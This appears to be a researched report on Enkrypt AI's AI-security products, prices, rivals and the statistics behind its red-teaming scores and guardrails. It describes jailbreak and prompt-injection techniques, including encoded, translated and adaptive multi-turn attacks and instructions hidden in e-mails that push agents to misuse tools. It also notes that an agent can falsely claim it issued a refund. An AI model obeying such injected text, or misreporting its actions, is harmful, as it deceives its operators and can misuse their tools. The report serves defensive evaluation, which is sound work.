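# Enkrypt AI's commercial products: red-teaming, guardrails and compliance tooling

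## What Enkrypt AI sells and who it competes with

Enkrypt AI, based in Boston, sells software for testing, filtering and documenting the behaviour of AI systems. Its buyers are organisations that want to deploy a chatbot or an AI agent for customers or staff and must first satisfy a security team, a legal department or a regulator. Two Yale PhDs founded the company: Sahil Agarwal, the chief executive, and Prashanth Harshangi, the chief technology officer. The company's funding announcement, *Enkrypt AI Raises $2.35M to Build a Visibility and Security Layer* (Newsfile, 2024), dates the founding to 2022, while VentureBeat's story on the same seed round gave 2023. At the time of the seed round, the company had no revenue and one product, Sentry, a gateway that checked what passed between users and a language model. Mid-sized and large firms in finance and life sciences were trying it out. Enkrypt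 AI now names technology, finance, healthcare, insurance and government as its markets.

On 4 August 2026 Anaconda, a supplier of Python and AI development software, announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI. Anaconda (2026) stated no price. It promised current users "no changes to existing products, plans, or support" but did not say for how long, and it left the details of a planned single platform for later. Integration has been modest so far. The products now appear as "Enkrypt AI by Anaconda" on Anaconda's web page *Ship Safer AI Faster*. According to a notice since added to the start-up's blog (Enkrypt AI, 2025), Enkrypt AI's risk scores appear beside the models offered in Kilo Code, a coding tool whose maker Anaconda had bought earlier.

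### The vocabulary

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Enkrypt AI uses software to write most of the attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is text meant to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker may type it into a chat window or hide it in a web page or document that the system will read.

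Hidden instructions do more damage once a system can act. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions with some autonomy, such as searching a database, sending an e-mail or changing a file. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anyone can publish an MCP server, so a company that connects one to its agent may be letting in code and text written by a stranger.

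A guardrail is software outside the model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block or alter them. Each check inside it is called a detector. One detector looks for personal data, another for prompt injection and another for toxic language.

### The products

Enkrypt AI presents its products as a loop. For example, the sample code in its *Turn AI governance and regulation into enforceable controls* includes the rule "The assistant must not provide medical advice." The policy engine turns such a rule into a control, a specific measure that someone can check, and links it to the source text. A person reviews and approves the control, and the red-teaming product can then generate tests from it. According to the company's *What is AI Red Teaming?*, the platform writes adversarial prompts, runs them against the customer's system, judges the responses and returns a scored report. Once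 the system is live, a guardrail enforces the same rule. According to the company's *Real-time control for Agents and AI systems that take action*, the guardrail also logs the policy, its version and a reason code for every decision, so that an auditor can trace a refusal to the clause behind it.

| Product | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | A description of the system under test, the risks or legal frameworks of interest, a choice of attack techniques | A report, a list of findings with severity and suggested fixes, tests to repeat before each release, a map of what the run covered |
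| Guardrails | Prompts, responses, retrieved documents and tool calls, in text, images or audio | A decision to approve, modify or block, with a log entry |
| Policy engine | Policy text or PDFs of regulations | A catalogue of controls, a table linking clauses to controls and evidence, a version history, exports |
| MCP scanner | A GitHub repository, an npm software package or the address of a running server | A vulnerability report |
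| MCP gateway | Tool calls and replies passing between an agent and its MCP servers | A decision to allow, modify, block or wait for human approval, with a log |
| Data risk audit | Datasets for training and fine-tuning, and documents that a system looks up | A sign-off packet, an inventory of sources, a ranked list of risks, a register of approved and blocked data |
| Coding-agent protection | The tool calls, files and add-on "skills" of coding agents | Blocks on dangerous actions, flags on altered files and suspicious skills |

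Enkrypt AI's *Continuously break your Agents* describes the red-teaming deliverables, and its *Approve what goes into AI* describes those of the audit. The audit's register separates permission to train on a dataset from permission to let a system look things up in it.

Enkrypt AI's *MCP Hub API Documentation* describes two ways the scanner works. A source scan fetches the code and analyses the tools it declares without running the server. A hosted scan connects to a live server and examines the tools it actually offers. The gateway then applies the results through an approved list of servers and tools, with guardrail checks on each call. The gateway's core is free and open source. Enkrypt AI's *Roll out MCP across your enterprise* lists the paid additions, including managed scanning, a central registry with approval steps, and exports for auditors.

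Enkrypt AI's tools for protecting coding agents appear to be the newest part of its range. Enkrypt AI describes ClawPatrol, a plug-in for the agent software OpenClaw, as having three layers. The first blocks dangerous tool calls before they run, using checks in the gateway's own code. Because these checks do not depend on the language model, a manipulated model cannot simply skip them. The second layer computes a fingerprint of the agent's working files every 60 seconds to catch changes. The third, Skill Sentinel, scans the packages of instructions that users install to give an agent new abilities. Anaconda now also advertises policy enforcement for Claude Code, Codex and Kilo, the coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Anaconda respectively.

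### Prices

Enkrypt AI's pricing page, *Secure your Agents in Production*, lists four plans. Explore is free. Launch costs $149 a month and suits a small team with one agent in production. Scale costs $1,499 a month and adds the MCP gateway, compliance audit reports, and red-teaming and guardrails for images and audio. Enterprise pricing is negotiated, and customers on that plan can run the software on their own servers. Paying annually takes about 10% off Launch and Scale.

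Each plan limits testing through credits, and a full red-team assessment needs 5,000 of them. Launch customers start with 5,000 credits and get 250 more a month, while Scale customers start with 10,000 and get 1,000 more a month. The opening balance therefore covers one full assessment on Launch or two on Scale. Unused credits roll over only up to twice the monthly allowance, so the monthly credits can never add up to another full assessment. Customers who want a full retest every quarter have to buy extra credits.

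Enkrypt AI's technical documentation describes a different scheme in *Credits and Usage*, with rates dated 28 August 2026. The plans are Free, Professional and Enterprise. Guardrails and red-teaming draw on separate credit balances, which reset each billing period. These rules apply only to accounts with credit metering switched on; for other accounts, the company counts requests. A buyer would need to ask which scheme a contract follows.

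Under the documented scheme the cost of a red-team run is

cost = target multiplier × Σ (base rate of a risk category × Σ attack multipliers)

where the outer sum runs over the risk categories and the inner one over the attacks in each. The attack multiplier is roughly the number of model calls an attack makes per prompt. In the company's example, a customer tests an agent for security and fraud risks, a category with a base rate of 10. One basic attack (multiplier 1) and one elaborate search for a working prompt (multiplier 12) give 10 × 13 = 130, and the surcharge of 1.5 for agents brings the run to 195 credits. The company's fixed jailbreak benchmark costs 1,496 credits, or 2,244 against an agent. The Professional plan grants 1,000 red-team credits a month, and Enkrypt AI rejects any request that would exceed the limit, so a Professional customer cannot run the benchmark at all without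 a larger allowance.

Guardrail checks cost far less. Screening a 3,000-character message for personal data, sexual content, toxicity and prompt injection takes 8 credits, 6 of them for the injection detector. The Professional plan's 100,000 guardrail credits would cover 12,500 such checks a month. A customer who screens both users' questions and the model's answers would use them up about twice as fast.

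Large buyers can also buy through Amazon's cloud marketplace. The price in the listing, AWS's *Enkrypt AI*, is $25,000 for twelve months with unlimited users, plus $0.01 per unit of additional use. The listing has no customer reviews.

### How the company finds buyers

Much of Enkrypt AI's selling starts with free offerings. Anyone can consult its safety leaderboard, which ranks language models by risk, take its online courses, ask for an "AI SafetyCheck" or submit an MCP server for scanning. According to the company's *Secure Your MCP Servers Before Attackers Exploit*, the scan report will arrive by e-mail, so the company gets the address of someone who may have just learned of a vulnerability.

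Enkrypt AI's reports on well-known models serve a similar purpose on a larger scale. The company has published studies of DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemini and AI21 models and of the guardrails that cloud providers supply. A document that appears to be its DeepSeek report, on the website breached.company (2025), includes passages promoting "Sentry Red Teaming", Enkrypt AI's own product. In their joint post on the acquisition for Anaconda, Agarwal and Anaconda's chief executive, David DeSanto, wrote that the research team had tested models from Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, "finding exploitable attack categories in every one". If every model fails, the finding does little to help a buyer choose among them, but it is a reason to buy a guardrail for any of them. Enkrypt AI openly connects its testing to its guardrails. In its text for AWS, the company calls red-teaming "ineffective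 without the ability to eliminate the threats it identifies", and guardrails are the next item on its price list. This doesn't make the findings false, but the firm measuring the problem also sells the remedy, which is a good reason to look closely at how it measures.

The customer evidence is thin. Enkrypt AI offers case studies on two named organisations, AI21 Labs and NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, and AI21 is also the subject of one of its published model reports. Anaconda publishes three testimonials. One is from Skyhigh, a security supplier that describes building Enkrypt AI's technology into its own product, so it is a business partner as much as a user. Another is from a vice-president at NetApp, who praises "extremely high precision" without giving a figure. The third is from an unnamed AI architect at Salesforce. In 2024 VentureBeat reported that Sentry had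 cut the rate of jailbreak vulnerabilities at an unnamed Fortune 500 company from 6% to 0.6%, but the model was Llama 2 7B, which was small even then.

Enkrypt AI is a compliance integration partner of OpenAI, which makes its audit and guardrail tools easily available to firms that use ChatGPT Enterprise. The investors section of Enkrypt AI's *Building Trust in the Agent Revolution, Together* shows the logos of two support programmes for young companies, Microsoft for Startups and Intel Liftoff, next to those of venture funds. Membership in such a programme is a much weaker endorsement than an investment.

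### What the analysts' labels are worth

The label Enkrypt AI repeats most often is "Cool Vendor in AI Security, 2025" from Gartner, a large technology research firm. Gartner gives it to young or small suppliers that its analysts consider innovative, without requiring their products to pass a test. Enkrypt AI overstates the label's meaning in a marketing FAQ, where it answers the question of which platform is best for securing generative AI by citing the label and calling itself "the leading platform".

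Jonathan Care, an analyst at the European firm KuppingerCole, gives a fuller assessment in *Generative AI Defense* (2025). He rated nine suppliers and placed Enkrypt AI among four "Overall Leaders", with Cisco, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft distributes the report from its marketing site.

| Supplier | Leader in | Strengths, according to Care | Challenges, according to Care |
|---|---|---|---|
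| Enkrypt AI | Overall, product, innovation | Covers text, images and audio; over 300 attack patterns; connects to many data-leak-prevention tools; runs in the cloud or on the customer's premises | Growing fast enough for the market; no detection of tampering with models; no watermarking; no presence in Asia-Pacific or Latin America |
| Cisco | Overall, product, innovation, market | Red-teaming across more than 200 threat categories; enforcement at network level; its own threat intelligence | Works best with other Cisco products; no explicit protection across images and audio |
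| F5 | Product, innovation, market | Over 10,500 attack prompts; customers can define guardrails in plain language | May require several F5 products with complex licences; no real-time scanning of uploaded files |
| Palo Alto Networks | Overall, product, innovation, market | One dashboard from model checks to live protection; builds on established security products | Works best with other Palo Alto products; no support for AI rules in China, Latin America or the Middle East |

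The attack counts in the table can't be used to rank the companies because they are in different units (patterns, categories, prompts). The companies' challenges are more informative. The large firms' challenges are mostly that their products depend on the rest of their catalogue, while Enkrypt AI's are limited reach and a few missing features.

The "leader" label is also not very selective, since seven of the nine suppliers are product leaders and eight are innovation leaders. None falls into the lowest class in any category. The product rating depends mainly on whether the required features are present and complete, and Care drew on the suppliers' own responses. A high rating therefore indicates that Enkrypt AI offers a wide range of features, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the guardrails stop or how many harmless messages they block. Care says the ratings should only help buyers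 draw up a shortlist, followed by detailed analysis and a trial. About 80% of enterprise sales in this market already include a trial.

Care also reports that Enkrypt AI holds an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 attestations. For these, outside auditors examine how the company protects its own and its customers' information, not whether its detectors work. Across the whole market, Care finds that most products catch basic prompt injections and jailbreaks, but that there is still little protection against multi-step attacks, injections hidden in documents and attempts to copy a model. That finding is hard to reconcile with the promise "Stay 100% protected" in Enkrypt AI's *Ship Fast, Ship Safe, Stay Ahead*.

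### The rivals

For many buyers, the nearest alternative is a tool from a supplier they already pay. Microsoft includes an AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its service for building AI applications. In November 2025, the company released a public preview that extends the tool from models to agents (Microsoft, 2025). Care notes that large platform companies often bundle AI security into wider contracts, which makes a separate purchase harder to justify.

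Free software also puts pressure on prices. Microsoft's agent runs on PyRIT, a free, open-source toolkit from the company's red team. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tests how well it prepares, carries out and reports attacks on agents. In October 2025, Cisco released an open-source MCP scanner that is a direct substitute for part of what Enkrypt AI offers. A firm with capable engineers can build a good deal from such tools, and a commercial supplier mostly adds upkeep, support and paperwork that an auditor will accept.

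Enkrypt AI also competes with specialist start-ups. Adversa AI concentrates on red-teaming, DeepKeep in Tel Aviv started in computer vision and had 45 staff when Care wrote, and NeuralTrust in Spain sells much the same range of functions as Enkrypt AI. By Care's count, investors put more than $200 million into such companies in 2024. Enkrypt AI's seed round was small by comparison, at $2.35 million. Care thought independent firms would struggle commercially against platform companies that already had the customers.

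Larger firms have been buying the specialists. In 2024, Agarwal told VentureBeat that Protect AI was the biggest rival; Palo Alto Networks has since bought it. (Care dates the closing to July 2024 but calls the integration recent in December 2025, so the year should probably be 2025.) F5 bought CalypsoAI in 2025. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the network-security company Fortinet announced its purchase of Virtue AI, on undisclosed terms, on 17 August 2026, thirteen days after the Enkrypt AI announcement. Virtue AI offers live protection and automated testing for AI systems. Check Point, another network-security company, announced in September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera, which specializes in detecting prompt injections, although Care's report that December still treats Lakera as independent.

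Anaconda is unlike the other buyers. F5, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks sell to security departments and can add AI protection to a firewall contract. Anaconda's users are the programmers and data scientists who build AI systems, and by its own count there are about 52 million of them. Enkrypt AI can now reach these users in a way that few of its rivals can. But security departments usually control the budget for its products, and Care found that suppliers with existing security contracts have the advantage there.

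## How the automated red-teaming works and what its scores mean

Enkrypt AI's red-teaming software writes attacks to suit the system under test. A fixed benchmark instead gives every model the same prompts. This makes models easy to compare, but developers can train on the prompts, and none of them concern a particular customer's rules. Enkrypt AI also runs a jailbreak benchmark, for which the customer supplies only the target.

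In a conventional penetration test, specialists look for flaws in code and access rights, and a flaw they find will usually still be there on the next try. A language model may refuse a prompt five times and comply on the sixth, so red-teamers measure how often an attack works. Agents need both kinds of testing. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a security community, recommends bypassing the model and sending forged tool calls to the access-control layer, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions won't stop an injection. Human red-teamers can invent attacks that a generator's designers never considered, but they are slow and expensive. Microsoft recommends using software to find possible problems and experts to analyse them.

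### One run, step by step

In an example from Enkrypt AI's *What's New*, a bank's support chatbot must never reveal another customer's data. To test it, the bank would first provide its web address, an access key, the model's name and the type of system (bare model, chatbot or agent). According to Enkrypt AI, the type of system affects both the prompts and the judges.

Next the bank chooses risk categories or compliance frameworks to test for, but not both. The choice affects how hard the test is. If the bank chooses a framework, Enkrypt AI tests each relevant category with only two techniques, the plain request and an encoded version of it. If the bank chooses categories, it also decides which techniques to use for each one.

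Enkrypt AI's *Attack Methods Reference* sorts attacks into three families. Baseline attacks make the forbidden request directly. Evasion attacks keep the request's meaning but change its form, for example by encoding it, translating it or putting it into an image. In adaptive attacks, a second model reads the target's replies and changes its approach from turn to turn. At the published rates, running the baseline attacks across all eight risk categories costs 68 credits, while one of the adaptive searches costs 816. Cheaper runs therefore use weaker attacks, so a low score from one means less.

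The software then writes prompts from the bank's description of the chatbot and its policy. Enkrypt AI's *Payload Guide* describes a slower route for customers who want to read the prompts before running them. A free analysis produces a list of topics, the customer edits it, and the software generates a set of prompts. The customer can also reuse a saved set after fixing a problem, which makes the comparison fairer because a new set might be easier.

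A separate judge, which Enkrypt AI's *Automated Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2025) calls the "Evaluator AI", assesses each response. The red-teaming report breaks the results down by category, sub-category and technique. According to Enkrypt AI's *Risk Category Catalog*, it also separates newly generated prompts from those in a curated library. The bank can then open individual records. If the chatbot always refuses direct requests but adaptive attacks often work, Enkrypt AI advises adding layers of defence, because a longer list of refusals won't help.

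The prompt generator originated in SAGE-RT, a method that Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI published in 2024. It starts from a taxonomy of harms, expands each category into narrower topics, has a model write text about them and turns that text into prompts. The method therefore doesn't need many hand-written examples. In April 2025, Enkrypt AI's *Securing AI Agents* still named SAGE as the source of its attack scenarios, along with a multi-turn attack called Goat++.

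The company has since rebuilt the interface. Customers used to pick from named tests, such as bias, toxicity and insecure code, and each encoding and language was a separate technique. They now pick broad categories, and the list of techniques has shrunk to 21, though it includes new attacks through images and speech. Customers can also probe a single goal or reach a model inside a private network. It is unclear how much of the 2024 method the current generator still uses.

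### Testing an agent

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. Red Hat (2026), introducing its open-source testing framework MiDojo, argues that companies need to test the whole system of model, tools and data. Enkrypt AI requires customers to list an agent's tools and generates test prompts from the list. If a tool's description allows refunds "up to $500", some prompts will test whether the agent exceeds that limit. If the agent can search the web, others will test whether it can be made to send requests it shouldn't. Vague descriptions produce generic tests, so the quality of a run depends partly on how specifically the customer describes the tools.

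When an attack succeeds, the agent actually calls the tool, so Enkrypt AI tells customers to test a staging copy or connect the tools to test data. The company said in 2025 that the judge considers both the tools the agent called and its reply. A careful customer will still compare the test records with the agent's own logs, since an agent can falsely say it issued a refund or issue one without mentioning it.

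### Three hundred categories or thirty-five

Enkrypt AI advertises "300+ risk categories", but the complete taxonomy in its documentation has 8 categories and 35 sub-categories. The two counts probably measure different things. On a trade-show demo page, Enkrypt AI labelled the 300 "Domain Specific Attack Categories", and Care's analyst report counted over 300 attack patterns. The 300 may be subdivisions of the sub-categories, since the taxonomy in the SAGE-RT paper had 32 sub-categories and 279 finer categories below them. If so, they are topics for prompts, and a customer won't find them as separate lines in a report.

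Pairing the 21 attack techniques with the 35 topic sub-categories gives 735 combinations, though many make no sense for a text-only system. *Enkrypt AI Releases Agent Risk Taxonomy to Secure Autonomous AI Systems* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) lists a separate set of 7 domains, 21 risk categories and over 100 scenarios for agents. A buyer learns more from the number of prompts a run sent in each sub-category, which the report includes, than from these totals.

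Some of the 35 fit the method poorly. A judge that reads one response at a time would struggle to detect unreliability under heavy load, or systematically worse outcomes for protected groups in decisions such as lending, which show up only when someone compares many decisions.

### Reading an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 8 of 200 attempts on a chatbot succeed, the rate is 4%, but another 200 similar prompts would probably give a slightly different rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 2.0% to 7.7%, so a rival chatbot that scored 6% on a test of the same size might be no worse.

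Even that interval is too narrow if the attempts resemble each other. Twenty requests, each disguised in ten ways, make 200 attempts, but if the model is weak on one topic, all ten versions of a request on that topic may succeed. Readers can't work out any interval for the figures in Enkrypt AI's 2025 post on agents, which gave a risk of 52% for goal hijacking and 14% for misuse of permissions without naming the agent or the number of attempts.

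A low rate is less reassuring when many people attack the system. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this, and one who keeps repeating a prompt the model always refuses will do worse. Still, a company with a public chatbot should expect some attacks to succeed and plan for what they could do.

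The overall rate also depends on the mix of techniques. If 100 plain requests produce no successes and 100 adaptive attacks produce 30, the overall rate is 15%. Adding 200 plain requests that also fail lowers it to 7.5%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. A buyer can compare two overall scores only if both runs used the same techniques in the same proportions.

Judge errors shift the score as well:

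measured rate = true rate × share of real failures caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the first chatbot's true failure rate is 4%, and the judge catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. Of 200 responses, it would flag about 7 of the 8 real failures and about 10 of the 192 harmless ones, for a score of 8.4%. More than half of the reported failures would be false positives, and even a perfect chatbot would score 5%. At high failure rates, the score is too low instead, so a true rate of 60% would come out as 56%. Microsoft warns users of its red-teaming tool about false positives and recommends reviewing results before acting on them. A buyer should ask Enkrypt AI for its judges' error rates, preferably for each category.

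### What a place on the leaderboard means

Enkrypt AI bases its public ranking of language models on five tests: bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The plain average of the five attack success rates is the "NIST Risk Score". The name refers to risks that the US standards institute describes; the institute doesn't award the score. The company then converts the average to a rating out of 5:

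rating = 5 − 0.08 × risk score

An average success rate of 25% gives a rating of 3, and 62.5% gives 0.

A plain average can hide a serious weakness. In an invented example, attacks on model A succeed 20% of the time in each of five tests, while attacks on model B succeed 10% of the time in four tests and 60% of the time in the weapons test. Both models average 20% and get a rating of 3.4.

The leaderboard also has a weighted "OWASP Score", which handles this case even worse. A test's weight depends on how many of OWASP's top ten risks for language models it touches and how high those risks rank. Insecure code gets a weight of 18, bias gets 17, and the other three tests get 10 each. Model A scores 20% and model B 17.7%, so B looks safer even though it complies with weapons requests three times as often.

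Another measure divides a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by its risk score. This ratio is very unstable for the safest models, because a fall in risk from 2% to 1% doubles it.

Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (July 2025) criticised Microsoft's model leaderboard for counting mild and severe violations equally and for omitting confidence intervals. Both criticisms also apply to Enkrypt AI's own average. Others are working on these problems. Snyk's *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026) describes a score that combines attack success with the damage an attack could do, and the Cloud Security Alliance is adding a confidence index to its ratings. Enkrypt AI's stronger criticism is that Microsoft relied on direct prompts, while real attackers use jailbreaks and long conversations.

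Anaconda now advertises more than 300 tested models and over 50,000 "dynamic" evaluations of each. With that many evaluations, sampling error should be under one percentage point if they are reasonably independent. The judge and the prompts are bigger concerns, because "dynamic" suggests that the models were not all tested on the same prompts. The documentation adds to the confusion, since Enkrypt AI describes a leaderboard that measures jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxicity.

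A buyer can reasonably use the ranking to drop the weakest models from a shortlist, and the category scores to decide where to test more thoroughly. Small gaps between models mean little. A model's rank also doesn't predict how the buyer's own application will behave, because the application's instructions, tools and guardrails affect the result.

### The MCP totals

The MCP scanner's published totals have changed in a way that is hard to explain.

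| Published | Servers | Vulnerabilities | Per server | Share of servers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,000 | About 5,200, from the average | 5.2 | 32% with a critical flaw |
| August 2026 | 25,000 | Over 143,000 | 5.7 | 73% with any flaw |
| Later product page | Over 64,000 | Over 103,000 | 1.6 | 48% with any flaw |

The first row comes from Enkrypt AI's *We Scanned 1,000 MCP Servers. ~33% Had Critical Vulnerabilities* (2025), and the others come from Anaconda. Anaconda says the August figures cover two months of scanning. A running total can't fall as the number of servers grows, so the company must have removed or merged earlier findings, changed its definition of a vulnerability, or counted a different set of servers. Anaconda gives no reason for the drop. If someone removed false alarms, the lower figure may well be more accurate, but then the August announcement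 overstated the problem.

The sample output in Enkrypt AI's *Get MCP Hub Scan Statistics* fits the August total. It shows 30,070 prompt-injection findings as 21% of all findings, which implies a total of about 143,000. Only 7% of servers in the sample have critical issues. This suggests that a typical finding is much less serious than the 2025 headline implied, but the evidence is weak because some of the other numbers are obviously placeholders.

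In the October 2025 post, Enkrypt AI claimed "98% accuracy on critical vulnerabilities" and no false positives among critical findings, but did not explain how either claim was checked. The post reports 26 vulnerabilities in a Kubernetes server by the developer feiskyer, while Enkrypt AI's scanning page lists 5 for what appears to be the same server. The developer may have fixed some flaws in between, or the scanner may have grouped them differently.

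Such totals can shrink a lot when the findings are checked. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of TrendAI had an AI agent search more than 19,000 MCP repositories, and it flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass to remove hallucinations left just over 15,000. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,287, had a different model recheck it, and reviewed the 438 that remained by hand. They confirmed 93 as exploitable, about 4% of the sample. In most of the rejected cases the AI had ignored the context, for example by reporting that an attacker could write to a database when the server allowed this anyway.

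Oliveira and Fiser confirmed exploitable flaws in some servers, including the feiskyer server, so Enkrypt AI's scanner does find real problems. But its totals depend on what counts as a vulnerability. Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing authentication, because most MCP servers lack it, whereas Enkrypt AI's most common finding was missing access controls, on 41% of servers. The researchers' 4% figure can't be applied to Enkrypt AI's scanner, but it shows why Enkrypt AI's totals need a similar manual check. When someone submits a server, Enkrypt AI publishes the results, including the server's name and flaws.

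### The seller of the test also sells the remedy

Enkrypt AI sells guardrails against the failures it finds, and its software can generate a guardrail policy from a finished run, according to the company's *AI Risk Categories*. Before a sale, the company has an incentive to use a strict judge, because a strict judge records more failures and so gives customers more reason to buy. After the sale, it has an incentive to use a lenient one, so that a retest shows the guardrail working.

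The best reply is that customers can check the score themselves. They can open every record at no extra charge and read the prompt, the response, the verdict and the judge's reasoning. Enkrypt AI's *Submit Eval Batch* also describes how customers can submit their own transcripts for scoring. Enkrypt AI's judge scores these too, so the results alone prove little, but a customer could have its own staff label 200 transcripts first and then compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. At 2 credits per transcript, the check would use 400 of the 500 credits that the free plan grants each month. If the sample included enough real failures, the comparison would give a rough estimate of how many the judge misses and how often it raises false alarms.

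This reply is fairly convincing for a customer's own runs. It is much less convincing for the leaderboard, which Enkrypt AI advertises as "Independent rankings", because the leaderboard shows percentages without the transcripts behind them. Inspecting transcripts also can't reveal attacks that nobody tried. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, likewise calls a clean run "evidence, not proof" when describing its own tests.

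### Other tools

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent starts from a curated set of prompts and disguises them with more than 20 attack strategies from PyRIT, according to Microsoft (2025). When testing agents, it can plant hostile instructions in the output of mock tools, which is a realistic test for prompt injection. But it supports only agents hosted in Foundry, and its tests for data leaks and prohibited actions are limited to single messages in English. In cloud runs, Microsoft also removes the harmful prompts from the results to protect readers, so customers see less than they would with Enkrypt AI.

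Nvidia's open-source scanner garak runs a library of attacks against a model and applies automatic detectors to the responses. It is better suited to broad scans of a model than to testing whether the model follows one company's rules, such as its refund policy.

Palo Alto Networks is a closer commercial rival. Its *Enhanced AI Red Teaming for AI Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes attacks that the software tailors to an agent, including attempts to misuse the agent's tools. According to the company's *Override Attack Success Status*, customers can correct a wrong verdict and have the software recalculate the score. Enkrypt AI's published list of functions doesn't include this, so its customers would have to recalculate the rate themselves.

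| Tool | What it tests | Openness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | Models, chatbots and agents, through text, images and audio | Customers can read full records; the prompt generator is proprietary | 500 free credits a month, then a paid plan |
| Microsoft | Text models and applications; agents only in Foundry | PyRIT is open source; cloud results omit harmful prompts | PyRIT is free; Foundry is a paid service |
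| garak | Mainly models | Fully open source | Free, apart from computing and model use |
| Palo Alto Networks | Models, applications and agents | Proprietary; customers can read and correct verdicts | Commercial licence |

Enkrypt AI offers the most over the free tools to a company whose agents run outside Foundry or accept images and speech. Before paying for a larger plan, that company should check the judge against transcripts its own staff have labelled.

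## How the guardrails work and how well they perform

Red-teaming finds failures before launch, and a guardrail should catch them once the system is live. Buyers can easily confuse guardrails with refusal training and access permissions. If a user asks the bank chatbot for another customer's data, which it must never reveal, refusal training by the model's developer makes the model itself likely to decline. A guardrail checks the request or the answer from outside the model and can block either. Access permissions limit the chatbot's database account to the logged-in customer's records. If they are set correctly, the chatbot can't leak another customer's balance even when the model and the guardrail both fail.

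Guardrails are popular partly because they are easier to change than models. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that retraining a large model takes a lot of data, computing and time, and that the resulting caution can be superficial. A company can update a small separate filter much faster when its policy changes. But most filters estimate how likely a text is to be harmful, so they miss some attacks and block some harmless messages.

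### One request through the API

Enkrypt AI's guardrail is a service that other software calls over the internet. In the sample request in Enkrypt AI's *Detect*, an application sends a text and switches on nine detectors. The text asks for a film script about a robot that makes a bomb, and includes an e-mail address and what look like passwords. The reply contains a summary, with one result per detector, and the scores behind it. The injection detector returns a probability of attack of 0.999996, and the toxicity detector returns 0.53. Both count as detections. The application must then either refuse the request or let it through.

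In the same sample, the summary shows no personal data even though the text includes an e-mail address, and the details list three "persons", one of which is the word "hello". This looks like a detection error, but the request and the reply contain slightly different texts, so the documentation may just be careless. Still, a buyer should test this detector on realistic data before relying on it.

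| Detector | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Injection attack | Prompt injections and jailbreaks, with a separate probability for each |
| Personal data | Names, contact details, passwords and keys, IP addresses; customers can add their own types |
| Toxicity | Abusive language, with separate scores for threats, insults and so on |
| NSFW | Sexual and other unsuitable content |
| Bias | Biased wording, with a suggested rewrite |
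| Topic and keywords | Text off an approved topic, or words the customer has banned |
| Sponge attack | Text meant to make a model waste computing resources |
| Similarity | Text close to the system's hidden instructions or to protected material |
| Policy violation | Text that breaks the customer's own written rules |
| Answer quality | Answers that are irrelevant, ignore the supplied context or invent facts |

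The policy detector is the most flexible of these. A customer can write a rule in plain language, such as "Do not allow any illegal or immoral activities", or refer to a saved policy. Enkrypt AI's *Detect with Guardrail* also describes structured rules, each with a severity and a note on whether it applies to the user, the assistant or both. The reply lists the rules that the text broke. If the detector finds a violation but can't identify which rule it concerns, it lists every rule in force. This default is cautious, but it can lead to log entries that include rules the text didn't break.

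A customer can save a set of detectors as a named guardrail and apply different ones to prompts and to responses. The service then also returns a message for the user or revised text.

### Before, during and after the model call

LiteLLM is software that routes a company's requests to different language models. According to LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails*, the software can call Enkrypt AI's checks at three points.

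A check before the model call holds the request until the check finishes. This is the safest choice for personal data because the model's provider never receives a blocked message, but the user has to wait for the check and then for the model. A check during the call examines the input while the model processes it, which hides most of the delay, but the provider has already received the text. A check after the call examines the answer and can catch a harmful one even when the request looked innocent.

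LiteLLM blocks a request if any detector flags it, so each extra detector adds false positives. If nine detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, together they block about 8.6% of those messages. LiteLLM also returns an error when it can't reach Enkrypt AI, so nothing gets through unchecked, but an outage at Enkrypt AI can stop the chatbot too. LiteLLM ignores detector settings in its own configuration file and uses only the policy saved with Enkrypt AI.

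### From text to actions

Checks on prompts and answers don't cover what an agent does in between. For example, a bank's agent might read an e-mail with hidden instructions and then call a payment tool, even though the user's request was ordinary. Enkrypt AI's MCP gateway is meant to cover these intermediate steps. According to Enkrypt AI's *guardrail types*, the gateway checks a server when the customer registers it, each tool before the agent can use it, and the inputs and outputs of every call.

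The gateway's list of approved servers and tools is much more dependable than its detectors because it works like an access permission. In an example from Enkrypt AI's *Enkrypt Secure MCP Gateway*, an attacker tricks an agent into calling "delete_repository" when it should only read a file. If that tool isn't on the list, the call fails, however persuasive the attacker's text was. The detectors can make the same mistakes as any other text filter. Their main advantage is that they can examine a retrieved e-mail or document before the model reads it.

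The list and the detectors cover only tools that the agent reaches through the gateway. Enkrypt AI says the gateway prevents unapproved use of AI assistants because all MCP traffic must pass through it, but the customer has to enforce that routing with its own network rules and account settings.

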